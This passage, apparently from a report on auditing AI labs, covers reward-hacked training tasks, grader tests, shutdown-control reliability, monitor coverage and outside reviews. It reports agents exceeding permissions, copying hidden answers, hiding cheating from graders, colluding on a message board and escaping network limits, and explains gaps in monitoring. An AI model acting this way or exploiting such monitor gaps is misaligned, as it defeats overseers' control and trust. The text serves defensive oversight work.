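Ordinary benchmarks are much less sensitive. If a model answers 80 percent of 500 questions correctly, chance typically moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points. A fault that ruined 0.8 percent of answers would lower it by only about 0.6 points. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It also says the damage was harder to see because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones.

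Nothing in the postmortem suggests that the three faults reached training. But reinforcement learning also needs text-generation software to produce the rollouts the model learns from. A similar fault there could put strange tokens into the training data without stopping the run.

### Tracing a fault to a change

Once a team has a test that fails, it can use *bisection* to find the change responsible. It tests a version halfway between the last good one and the first bad one, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats. Ten tests are enough to search about 1,000 changes.

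An intermittent fault makes bisection much slower. If a bad version fails the test only one time in five, a single pass is weak evidence that a version is good. To be about 95 percent sure of getting all ten decisions right, the team would have to see 24 passes in a row before calling a version good, so the search could take up to 240 runs. Overlapping faults make the search harder still, because a version can remain bad after the team has removed one of them.

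Bisection also finds the change that exposed a fault, which may not be the change that introduced it. In Anthropic's case, it would have led to the August 26 rewrite, although the defect was already in the TPU software. Anthropic protected users by reversing the rewrite for one model after another, including Sonnet 4, on which it could not reproduce the problem. To repair the fault, it replaced the approximate method with an exact one and worked with the compiler's engineers on a correction.

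The case suggests that workarounds are another place to look for latent faults. Large programs accumulate them, and engineers often label them in the code. An auditor could list them, switch each one off in a test environment and see what breaks. Some will prove unnecessary, but others may be masking a fault that nobody has properly diagnosed.

When a suspected training fault has no simple failing test, a team can replay part of the run from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. The team keeps the machines the same, unlike in a search for defective accelerators, and runs the old and new software on identical data. If the results first differ at step 312, for example, the team can investigate that step. A perfect match is only weak evidence that the software has no fault, because both versions may contain the same one.

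Replay depends on good records of the software versions, settings, data order and random numbers. It is harder in reinforcement learning, because a model's rollout may include replies from websites or other programs that have since changed. The team can avoid this problem by keeping the old rollouts and replaying only the grading and the weight updates.

### What automated code review can find

Automated review is useful for the long list of small source changes that an inventory may produce. According to International Business Times UK, OpenAI's security tools detected the significance of the February change to Brotli after the maintainers had overlooked it. An AI reviewer could check, for every fix made to a package since the installed version, whether the unfixed fault could do harm in the developer's own system. People could then concentrate on the few faults that seemed dangerous.

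One success doesn't show how often such tools miss a flaw. The tools can also report plausible faults that don't exist, so a team should confirm each report with a test before rewriting anything.

The TPU fault shows another limitation of reading code. Anthropic's instruction to find the most probable tokens was reasonable, but the chip executed it incorrectly. A reviewer who read only Anthropic's code would have had little reason to object. Automated review therefore complements a reference implementation but can't replace it. It also can't judge a task whose written goal is wrong unless someone asks it to examine the goal.

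### Tasks that no model has solved

The Hugging Face incident began in a test called ExploitGym, in which agents had to find and use security weaknesses. Its creators had warned that some of the tasks might be impossible. OpenAI found in its records that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their unintended message board, 93 percent were among these 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

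The figures are good evidence that unsolved tasks attracted the unwanted behaviour, but they don't show that all 198 tasks were broken, because some may only have been very difficult. If a model has one chance in a thousand of solving a task, it will fail all of a thousand independent attempts more than a third of the time. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to use the message board as tasks got harder and as they spent longer reasoning, which could happen with a sound task too.

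An auditor can leave the distinction for later and start by listing the tasks that no model has solved, which requires only the old scores. People can then work through those tasks and check whether the necessary files, tools and permissions exist.

### How a faulty task changes a model

Training tasks can have the same defects as the ExploitGym test, and their scores, unlike ExploitGym's, change the models' weights. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks but says unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration errors and the scale of training make it difficult to ensure that every task is solvable as intended.

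In one training task, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent exceeded its intended permissions to change it and received a positive reward. Another agent had to recreate a software library by comparing its own program's outputs with those of a hidden original. It gained access to the original and copied it, and was rewarded for that too.

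Such rewards can have a surprisingly strong effect because of how reinforcement learning uses scores. In one common method, the model attempts each task several times, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. The difference determines how strongly training encourages or discourages what the model did in that attempt.

If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, and 12 of 16 attempts at a sound task succeed, the average score is 0.75 and each success gets a push of +0.25. If 15 attempts at an impossible task fail honestly and one cheats its way to a score of 1, the average is 0.0625 and the cheating attempt gets a push of about +0.94, nearly four times as much as an honest success on the sound task. The 15 honest attempts each get a push of about −0.06, which slightly discourages honest behavior.

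If the model never cheats, every attempt at an impossible task scores 0 and the task has no effect on the weights. The task can sit in the training set for months as a latent fault until the model finds a way to cheat. From then on, cheating becomes more common and the average score rises. The run does not crash, and an engineer who watches only the scores may think the model is learning to solve a hard problem.

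A grader can encourage cheating by being too strict as well as too lenient. If it rejects correct work, honest solutions get no reward, and the only attempts that score are those that guess what the grader will accept or find the answer elsewhere.

### How common faulty tasks are

Some of the best evidence comes from an audit OpenAI published in February 2026. It examined 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which are drawn from real programming projects and use automated tests to decide whether a model has repaired the code. At least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* cover the results.

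That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked problems that models often failed to solve, and flawed tests cause such failures. Still, 59.4 percent of 138 is about 82 problems, so roughly 16 percent of the benchmark would be faulty even if the other 362 problems were all sound. That is high for a public benchmark whose name refers to an earlier check by human reviewers. Training tasks that only one company sees may well be worse, although a company that checks them carefully could do better.

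Checking problems that models fail is a sensible way to find graders that are too strict, but a poor way to find lenient ones, because models usually pass tasks with lenient graders. An auditor needs a second sample from the tasks with high scores. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so a correct answer may be memorized even when the test is sound.

### Testing the grader

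A developer can test a grader much as it tests a chip, by giving it work for which the right score is already known.

| Submission | Correct score | What a wrong score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A sound solution written by a person | Pass | The task is broken or the grader rejects correct work |
| A sound solution that uses a different approach | Pass | The grader accepts only one approach |
| An empty or unchanged answer | Fail | The grader rewards doing nothing |
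| A cheat from an old rollout | Fail | Training would reward that cheat again |

The second row is easy to forget. If the same person wrote the solution and the tests, the first row may pass even though the tests require details that the task never mentions. The fourth row becomes more useful as a team adds each new cheat it discovers. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has seen, and rerunning them would show whether later grader changes had brought any back.

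These tests cannot reveal a kind of cheating that nobody has seen before. To find new kinds, people have to read high-scoring rollouts. Good ones to read come from tasks whose success rate has suddenly jumped, or tasks on which one attempt succeeded after hundreds had failed. Reviewers will not always agree on whether a rollout shows cheating, because, as OpenAI notes, discovering a hidden shortcut can be exactly what a developer wants from an intelligent agent.

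On September 29, 2026, OpenAI proposed broader practices for reinforcement learning. The Indian Express reports that they include cleaning training datasets with AI agents and manual review, and tuning graders to penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. Penalties help if the grader detects most attempts, but an undetected cheat still earns the full reward, so training could favour the cheats that are hardest to detect.

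The models in the Hugging Face investigation sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automated graders, but OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. Manual review is therefore worth doing even when an automated grader seems to work well, at least until models start trying to deceive human reviewers too.

### Graders that see the model's reasoning

A grader can also score the right task correctly but receive information it should not have, as happened at Anthropic when graders received some of Claude Mythos's chains of thought. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September proposals would withhold a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders.

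This fault is easy to test for. An engineer can put a unique phrase into the reasoning part of a test rollout and search for it in everything the grader receives. The engineer can also run the grader on two rollouts that differ only in their reasoning. A grader that does not receive the reasoning should give both the same score, apart from random variation.

Checking a small random sample of real rollouts would also have a good chance of finding an error as large as Anthropic's. If 8 percent of rollouts expose their reasoning, a sample of 50 has about a 98 percent chance of including at least one that does. However, the error may affect only a few types of task, and the sample might include no rollouts from a rare type. The developer should therefore test every type separately, and test again whenever someone changes the code that passes rollouts to the grader.

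Correcting a grader stops it from rewarding the wrong thing, but it does not change what a model has already learned. The developer also has to find every model trained with the faulty version, including models that learned from an affected model's outputs. It can then return to a checkpoint from before the fault and repeat the training. If it keeps the affected model instead, it should rely less on monitors that read that model's reasoning.

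## Testing monitors and shutdown controls that may have failed unnoticed

Safeguards that are rarely used can easily develop faults that nobody notices. A shutdown control, for example, does nothing on most days, so if it breaks in October and nobody needs it until March, it will appear to work for five months. Faults in chips, compilers and graders can at least leave traces in the results, because these components are used throughout a training run.

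A missing emergency tool can also go unnoticed until it is needed. On its status page, OpenAI describes an outage in which a group of GPU machines lost their network connections. Engineers had no emergency tool for restoring the connections quickly. This had done no harm before, but it made the outage longer.

### Failure on demand

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, rates an idle safeguard by its average *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it doesn't work when something calls on it. For a single safeguard that people test at regular intervals, engineers use the approximation

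probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

where λ is the rate of undetected failures and T is the time between proof tests. Failures that set off their own alarm don't count towards λ, because someone can repair them straight away.

The safeguard works just after a successful test. If it fails at a rate of λ per day, the chance that it has failed after *t* days is about λ*t*, which reaches about λ*T* by the next test, *T* days later. The safeguard could be needed at any point between tests, so the average chance that it has already failed when needed is about λ*T*/2.

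If undetected failures occur once per 1,000 days on average, the failure rate λ is 0.001 per day. With testing every 30 days, the safeguard's average probability of failing when needed is about 0.001 × 30 / 2 = 0.015, or one in 67. Testing every 180 days raises that probability to about 0.09, or one in 11.

To stop a model, a monitor has to notice the problem and a control has to act on the alert. The standard adds up the figures for these parts, because a failure in any one of them can prevent the shutdown. If both have the λ above, and a team tests the monitor every 30 days and the shutdown control every 180 days, the total is about 0.105. Testing the monitor every day would only reduce this to about 0.09. Testing both every 30 days would reduce it to 0.03.

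### When the formula is too optimistic

The most important assumption is that the proof test detects every failure. Say the test detects only 80 percent of them, and the other 20 percent stay hidden until engineers replace the safeguard after two years. With a test every 30 days, the two groups contribute

- detectable failures: 0.8 × 0.001 × 30 / 2 = 0.012
- undetectable failures: 0.2 × 0.001 × 730 / 2 = 0.073

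The total is 0.085, nearly six times the original 0.015. Daily tests would lower it only to about 0.073, so this team needs a better test more than a more frequent one. A test might be this weak if it checked that the shutdown service answered a message but never made the service stop a job.

The formula also assumes that λ is constant. This is reasonable for many electronic parts in the middle of their lives, but software doesn't wear out. It usually breaks when someone changes it or something it depends on. A shutdown control can work for 200 days and then stop working because a team has introduced a new type of job. A developer should therefore test after every change that could affect a safeguard, as well as on fixed dates.

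A monitor can get worse even if nobody changes it. OpenAI says that some of its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chains of thought reveal. A monitor that relies on chains of thought could have lower recall on Astra than on an older model, so each new model should require a new test of the monitor.

For a safeguard that worked at its last test, λT/2 approximates the average probability that it will fail when needed, where λ is its failure rate and T is the time between tests. If a shutdown control has never had permission to stop a certain type of job, its probability of failure for that type is 1, however small λ is.

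### The shutdown that failed on September 20

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be working offline got past its network restrictions and asked an outside chatbot for help with its task. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models After Agent Bypasses Internet* gives this date, quoting OpenAI's incident report. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) also places the event on the weekend before September 26. Some reports give the date as September 2.

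According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, until engineers stopped it by hand.

The run continued for up to two and three-quarter hours after the model had reached the internet. Detection took at most 15 minutes of that time, which is all a perfect monitor would have saved. A working shutdown control could have prevented most of the remaining delay.

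It is unclear why the manual stop took so long. If OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm applied to this alert, staff should have ended the run about two hours sooner, even without the automatic control. They may still have been investigating, or they may have thought the automatic control had already worked. The second possibility would be a drawback of automation that λT/2 does not include, since people may react more slowly when they trust a safeguard that has failed.

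The shutdown control may have been faulty from the start. On August 26, OpenAI still described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as an end goal, so the control that failed less than four weeks later was probably new or incomplete. If so, one full test of the control on this type of run, before the run began, would have helped more than any schedule of later tests.

The safety case for the run, as quoted by NDTV Profit, also had a gap. OpenAI had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Only the second assumption held, and neither covered whether anything would stop the run after an alert. The full document may have addressed this, but if it didn't, an auditor could have found the omission just by reading it. After the incident, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models while it repaired its controls.

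### Testing the whole chain

A full proof test starts a harmless job of the same type as the real one, gives the monitor something that should raise an alert, and measures how long the model keeps producing output. Testing the monitor and the shutdown control separately is easier, but both can pass while the connection between them is broken. The team should repeat the test for every type of job, and sometimes at night, because the process also depends on people responding.

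Few teams would want to interrupt a large training run to test a shutdown control. They can instead use the control to end runs that were about to finish anyway, which loses little training time. This tests the control under real conditions, but it doesn't test the monitor.

OpenAI has since built a central shutdown system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each research job gets an identification number, which it must send with every request for model output. The software that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If a monitor has ordered the job to stop, Control Room refuses further requests, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds. OpenAI put the check in the software that runs the models because it has fewer versions than research code, which changes often and differs from team to team. An auditor therefore has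 fewer things to test.

If Control Room goes down, the system denies all requests, which engineers call *failing closed*. This makes a hidden failure obvious, because researchers will complain within minutes if all their jobs stop. According to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель при*, this protection covered research on the most advanced models first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other research within days. But one outage can halt a company's research. Staff with deadlines may then ask for exceptions, so an auditor should ask for a list of any the company has granted.

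Other failures would still be silent. Control Room could be running normally and approve a job it should have refused, or a job could run without being registered. The Insider reports that OpenAI constantly checks for unregistered jobs. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the research process may keep running after it loses access to the model, so a proof test should also check what the rest of the job does.

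The 35 seconds begin only when the order to stop arrives. If the alert on September 20 had triggered that order directly, the model would have stopped within about 16 minutes of reaching the internet. If staff had first used the full 30 minutes to decide, the model would have run for more than 45 minutes after reaching the internet. CIOL also reports that OpenAI hasn't published independent test results for Control Room, or figures for how often it has stopped a job or how often a false alert caused the stop.

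### Replaying a recorded incident

A shutdown test can show that a model stops on command, but not that a monitor would detect a real incident and issue the command. Engineers can check this with *replay testing*, in which they run the stored record of an earlier incident through the current monitor and note when it first raises an alert. This is safe because no model is acting during the test. Engineers feed the monitor the events in their original order, so that at each point it has only the information that was available then.

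OpenAI has reported two such results for the Hugging Face incident. In August, it estimated that the monitors it was then using would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Business Today reported that in the October replay, an expanded system raised the alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI carried out the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check.

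OpenAI had already improved the monitor with "the hindsight of our investigation", so a good result was likely even if the monitor had become no better at detecting anything else.

A developer can reduce this problem by setting some incidents aside, keeping their records from the engineers who improve the monitor, and scoring the monitor only on those records. All transcripts from one incident have to stay on the same side of the split, because they may be nearly identical. Most developers will have few serious incidents to divide, so they may also need simulated attacks or records from other companies. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company also uses simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic and red-teaming. But OpenAI did not publish detection rates, so outsiders cannot compare the monitor's performance on old and new incidents.

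The monitor caught the September incident, which was a new case, but even a monitor with low recall could catch one incident. Known incidents also tend to overrepresent monitors' successes, because developers often learn about incidents from their own monitors. If the monitor had missed a similar event that month, the public might never have heard of it.

A replay should include ordinary days as well as the incident, because a monitor that raised an alert about everything would have caught the July agents immediately but would be useless. False alarms already limit what OpenAI's system can do. OpenAI acknowledges that only alerts about frontier training can reach someone at any hour. Other alerts reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off alerts about internal use of Codex, its coding agent.

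These limits make the replay less reassuring, because the July incident began in an evaluation rather than a training run. If the working-hours rule applies to evaluations like that one, an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday could wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, which is about twice the 30-hour margin in the replay. A convincing replay would send the alert through the real on-call system and record when a person read it and what they decided.

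### Several layers can miss more than one

OpenAI's monitoring system has up to four layers. The first uses *activation probes*, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal calculations. In the second, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, an AI investigator examines the full history. For sensitive work, an automated investigation then compares that history with network logs to determine whether to alert a person.

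In a layered monitor, a real problem reaches a person only if every layer recognises it, unlike in a sandbox with several walls, where an agent has to get past every wall to escape. If three hypothetical layers recognise 95, 90 and 90 percent of the real problems they see, only 77 percent reach a person. The later layers are meant to remove false alarms and save computing power, and they can only lower the recall.

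OpenAI sends the next layer a random 5 percent of the activity that the probes haven't flagged, to catch some of what they miss. If the probes miss 40 cases in a month, the sample will contain two of them on average, and there is about a 13 percent chance that it contains none. Sampling is a good way to discover that the probes often miss something, but it is weak protection against one rare and dangerous event, because a single missed case has a 95 percent chance of staying out of the sample.

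NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised* explains that frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic go straight to the AI reviewer, so the most sensitive work doesn't depend on the probes.

### Accuracy and coverage

OpenAI's monitors received none of the evidence in July because they were not running on the evaluations in which the incident began. When OpenAI later ran the monitors on the records, they were very effective at flagging the activity.

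A monitor's accuracy describes how well it judges the activity it sees, while its *coverage* is the share of activity it sees at all. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, likewise separate the claim that monitors run everywhere inside a company from the claim that they would detect a model running out of control. If problems are equally common in monitored and unmonitored work,

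share of problems found = coverage × recall

With 60 percent coverage and 95 percent recall, a developer finds 57 percent of the problems. Raising recall to 99 percent increases this only to about 59 percent, while raising coverage to 90 percent instead increases it to more than 85 percent.

High average monitoring coverage can hide a dangerous gap, because problems are rarely spread evenly. Before July, OpenAI monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its internal coding agents. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), it had concentrated on work that could combine advanced models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. That was a sensible priority, but the hacking evaluations also gave capable models tools and ran with reduced safeguards. An auditor should therefore ask for monitoring coverage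 by type of work and start with the types where staff have deliberately switched off other safeguards.

In August, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools and involve models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. The extra computing gives developers a reason to leave low-risk work unmonitored, which is defensible as long as someone rechecks the risk whenever the model or its tools change.

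Monitoring can also cover less than a company believes. The outside review of OpenAI's monitoring found that about 10 percent of the Codex traffic the company meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. Replaying incidents could not have exposed this gap, because a replay delivers every record to the monitor. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the flaws the reviewers found.

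A better check is to compare the number of jobs run by the software that serves the models with the number the monitor has reviewed. If the software has run 10,000 jobs and the monitor has reviewed 9,000, a tenth of the jobs went unreviewed, and the developer can find this out without knowing what happened in any of them. Control Room's identification numbers should make the comparison easier, because an auditor could match the two sets of records job by job. The count of jobs run has to come from a system that doesn't depend on the monitor, or the same fault could remove a job from both sets.

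## Who carries out the audit and what regulators can require

Two people from outside OpenAI found the gap in its monitoring of Codex. OpenAI's own engineers had more time and knew the system better, but outsiders can notice things that insiders no longer think to question. How much outsiders notice, and how much the public hears about it, depends on the company's terms of access.

An auditor's independence depends on who pays for the audit, who sets its scope, who controls access to the evidence and who decides what to publish. An auditor can be independent in some of these respects but not others. METR and Redwood Research carried out two reviews at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, on quite different terms.

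### The August report

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did during the Hugging Face incident. Two of the investigators were from METR and one was from Redwood, and they spent six days on site at OpenAI over three visits. Their report was 91 pages long, and OpenAI's own was 37, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

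OpenAI did not pay for the assessment, in line with METR's standard policy, but it gave the reviewers about $400,000 in free model credits. They needed the credits to work through more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The reviewers gained nothing personally from the credits, but they could not have done the work in six days without them, and OpenAI could have refused to provide them.

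OpenAI had a large say in the scope. It set the period at June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the last question, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

The agreement excluded the questions that matter most in a search for hidden faults: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, how well the safeguards had worked and whether the planned repairs were adequate. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also called *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the reviewers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims. Their work is good evidence of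 what the agents did during one week in July, but no evidence that the rest of OpenAI's infrastructure is sound.

The reviewers' access improved over time. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. That set could easily have missed agents that used the message board without joining the break-in. For the third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, which it selected with a simpler search for agents that had interacted with the main message board.

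The reviewers then checked whether the larger set was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, although parts of many transcripts were missing. An auditor can use the same check on almost any records a company hands over, provided there are records from a different system to compare them with.

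The reviewers could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not run the main model behind the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted, so they could not test whether it behaved better in a slightly different situation.

The reviewers also depended on OpenAI for their tools. They delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity in the incident. Wijk and colleagues report that these analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and that the agents' biases had probably coloured the reviewers' impressions. In fault-tree terms this is a possible common-cause failure, because a model may rate behaviour in a transcript as acceptable if it would have done the same. Having a second model from another developer read the transcripts would be a sensible check.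 If OpenAI didn't want to send them to a competitor, the reviewers could run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on OpenAI's machines.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version except a general description of the scope and terms. The private report quoted the models' raw reasoning more than 100 times, and OpenAI allowed 30 such quotations in public. The reviewers could say whether the cuts mattered, and they state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

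Wijk and colleagues knew that a damaging report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. But no contract can remove this pressure, and any auditor who needs an invitation will feel it, even one who takes no money.

### More access, less to publish

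The second review began on July 21, the day OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the attack. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of work by one person from each organisation. The two reviewers could read OpenAI's code, its monitors' instructions and settings, and its internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They wanted to know how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored and whether agents could interfere with the monitoring.

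The reviewers found several weaknesses that could have let agents' actions escape monitoring. They assessed the system only as it stood on or before July 21, so their findings do not cover the changes OpenAI was already making.

The public learned much less from this review than from the August one. The full report is 61 pages and internal to OpenAI. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary, that OpenAI could redact it, and that they could not independently disclose the redactions. Readers can't tell whether the summary leaves out something important. As with a full fault tree, OpenAI had good reason to keep the details secret, but it had little reason to hide whether anything is missing.

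OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published. Checking the repairs would probably take far less time than the original search, since the reviewers already know what to test. A developer that wants outsiders to trust its repairs should invite the same reviewers back for a few days.

The terms on which outside evaluators can publish their findings about OpenAI have changed several times within a year. In June, METR (2026) described only an "informal understanding" that OpenAI would review METR's findings for confidential material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a more formal arrangement in November. Six people from Apollo, which tests whether models work against their developers' intentions, will spend four months inside OpenAI and may publicly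 explain the conditions and limits of their work.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms in more detail. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

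OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire on the same day. Under the agreements, each assessor receives the resources its evaluation needs. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

This difference matters more for an audit than for an ordinary evaluation. If Apollo wants to know whether training rewarded a certain behaviour, it can list the records it needs. An auditor looking for an unknown fault often can't, because a strange entry in one log may lead to a settings file that nobody had thought relevant. If each step needs a new request, the auditor will follow fewer leads, and company staff will know where the search is heading.

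### What insiders can do better

Outsiders can lose a lot of time to simple misunderstandings. Many messages on the agents' board contained the term "PHASEONE". Wijk and colleagues first thought it meant a phase of a large project and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Someone who worked with the agents every day might have recognised it sooner.

Insiders are also better placed to carry out large reviews. A visiting team of three could not carry out OpenAI's lookback review. Insiders can start on the first day without a contract, and they can inspect confidential systems without raising concerns about leaks. OpenAI's staff also built the test that exposed the Brotli flaw.

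One reason to use outside auditors is their skill. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how a team from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent and found two new vulnerabilities. The team at first thought neither would be useful to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack on the AI agent itself, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. The team members knew both ordinary computer security and AI agents, and they found a combination that OpenAI's own tests had missed.

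The case rests mostly on incentives. An internal auditor may have to tell a manager that a product launch should wait, or that a colleague's design caused the incident. At OpenAI in July, people knew about the message board, but the leaders who decided on the restart did not. An internal audit team might not have solved this, because it would have depended on the same people to report what they had seen. It would have had a better chance if it had reported to the board of directors and could question any team directly.

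Using an outside firm helps only partly. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings of its own investigation and suggest improvements. Such a firm brings experience from many other break-ins, but the client normally chooses the task and owns the report.

Insiders can search everything, and outsiders can then re-examine a random sample of what the insiders cleared. If the outsiders check 60 cleared items and find no mistakes, they can be about 95 percent confident that the insiders were wrong about fewer than 5 percent of all the items they cleared. This assumes that the outsiders draw the sample themselves and would recognise a mistake. The outsiders should also repeat the tests of the most important repairs, which the October reviewers have not yet done.

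### When the auditor has an incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had to investigate itself in 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on July 28, during a routine test of hacking skill. Agents under test had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents* attributes 19 separate instances to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI knew of no real-world harm but treated the matter as a serious security incident.

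Some of the faults were in AISI's own set-up. Cyber Daily reports that the institute configured the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive attempts. The testers also wrongly assumed that they did not need to tell models with alignment training to avoid manipulating people. The misconfigured tasks closely resemble the impossible tasks in ExploitGym, which a different organisation built.

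AISI is independent of the companies whose models it tests, but in this case it was investigating its own mistakes. It set the scope of the investigation, held the evidence and decided what to publish. It admitted errors in a technical report and followed this in October with a study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. This openness is reassuring, but a separate reviewer could still have asked whether earlier tests had the same fault.

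Outside auditors who bring their own test environment add a component to the system they are auditing. The developer should include that environment in its failure-mode analysis, and the contract should specify who investigates if something goes wrong there.

### When the law requires a report

All the outside reviews of OpenAI described so far were voluntary. Most legal duties begin only after someone has been harmed. The table compares the main rules in the European Union, California and New York. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

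| | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights. The Code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after a loss of control or misuse of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Broadly the same events as in California |
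| Deadline for the first report | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Root-cause analysis | Yes, under the Code | Not in the report itself | Not in the report itself |
| Inspection by officials | The European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, including through its source code | No routine inspection | No routine inspection |
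| Power to forbid a restart of training | Not expressly, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the market | None expressly | None expressly |

The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring an audit. A developer that has signed it must include in its incident report a root-cause analysis, any failures of its safeguards and any related pattern of near misses. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers that breach their duties under the Act.

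SB 53 is stronger than the table suggests. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. OpenAI states in its framework that an incident investigation includes determining "the root cause, scope, and impact", so doing this is arguably now a legal duty for the company. OpenAI makes no firm commitment to the next step, a retrospective to record the lessons, which it "may" conduct "if needed". A developer can also change its framework, provided it publishes the change and gives a reason.

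It is unclear whether any of these rules covered the Hugging Face attack. There are no reports of deaths or injuries. The relevant trigger in California would be a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents mainly tried to deceive the test's automated scorer, not people, and a lawyer could argue that the scorer is neither a control nor a monitor. If the law did apply, OpenAI had until August 4 to report the incident, 15 days after discovering it on July 20.

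The European deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is five days, or July 25 in this case. But the AI Act deals mainly with models on the European market, and the model behind most of the attack was an internal prototype. OpenAI applies its framework to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. The incident fits that description fairly well, but the wording is vague enough that OpenAI could disagree.

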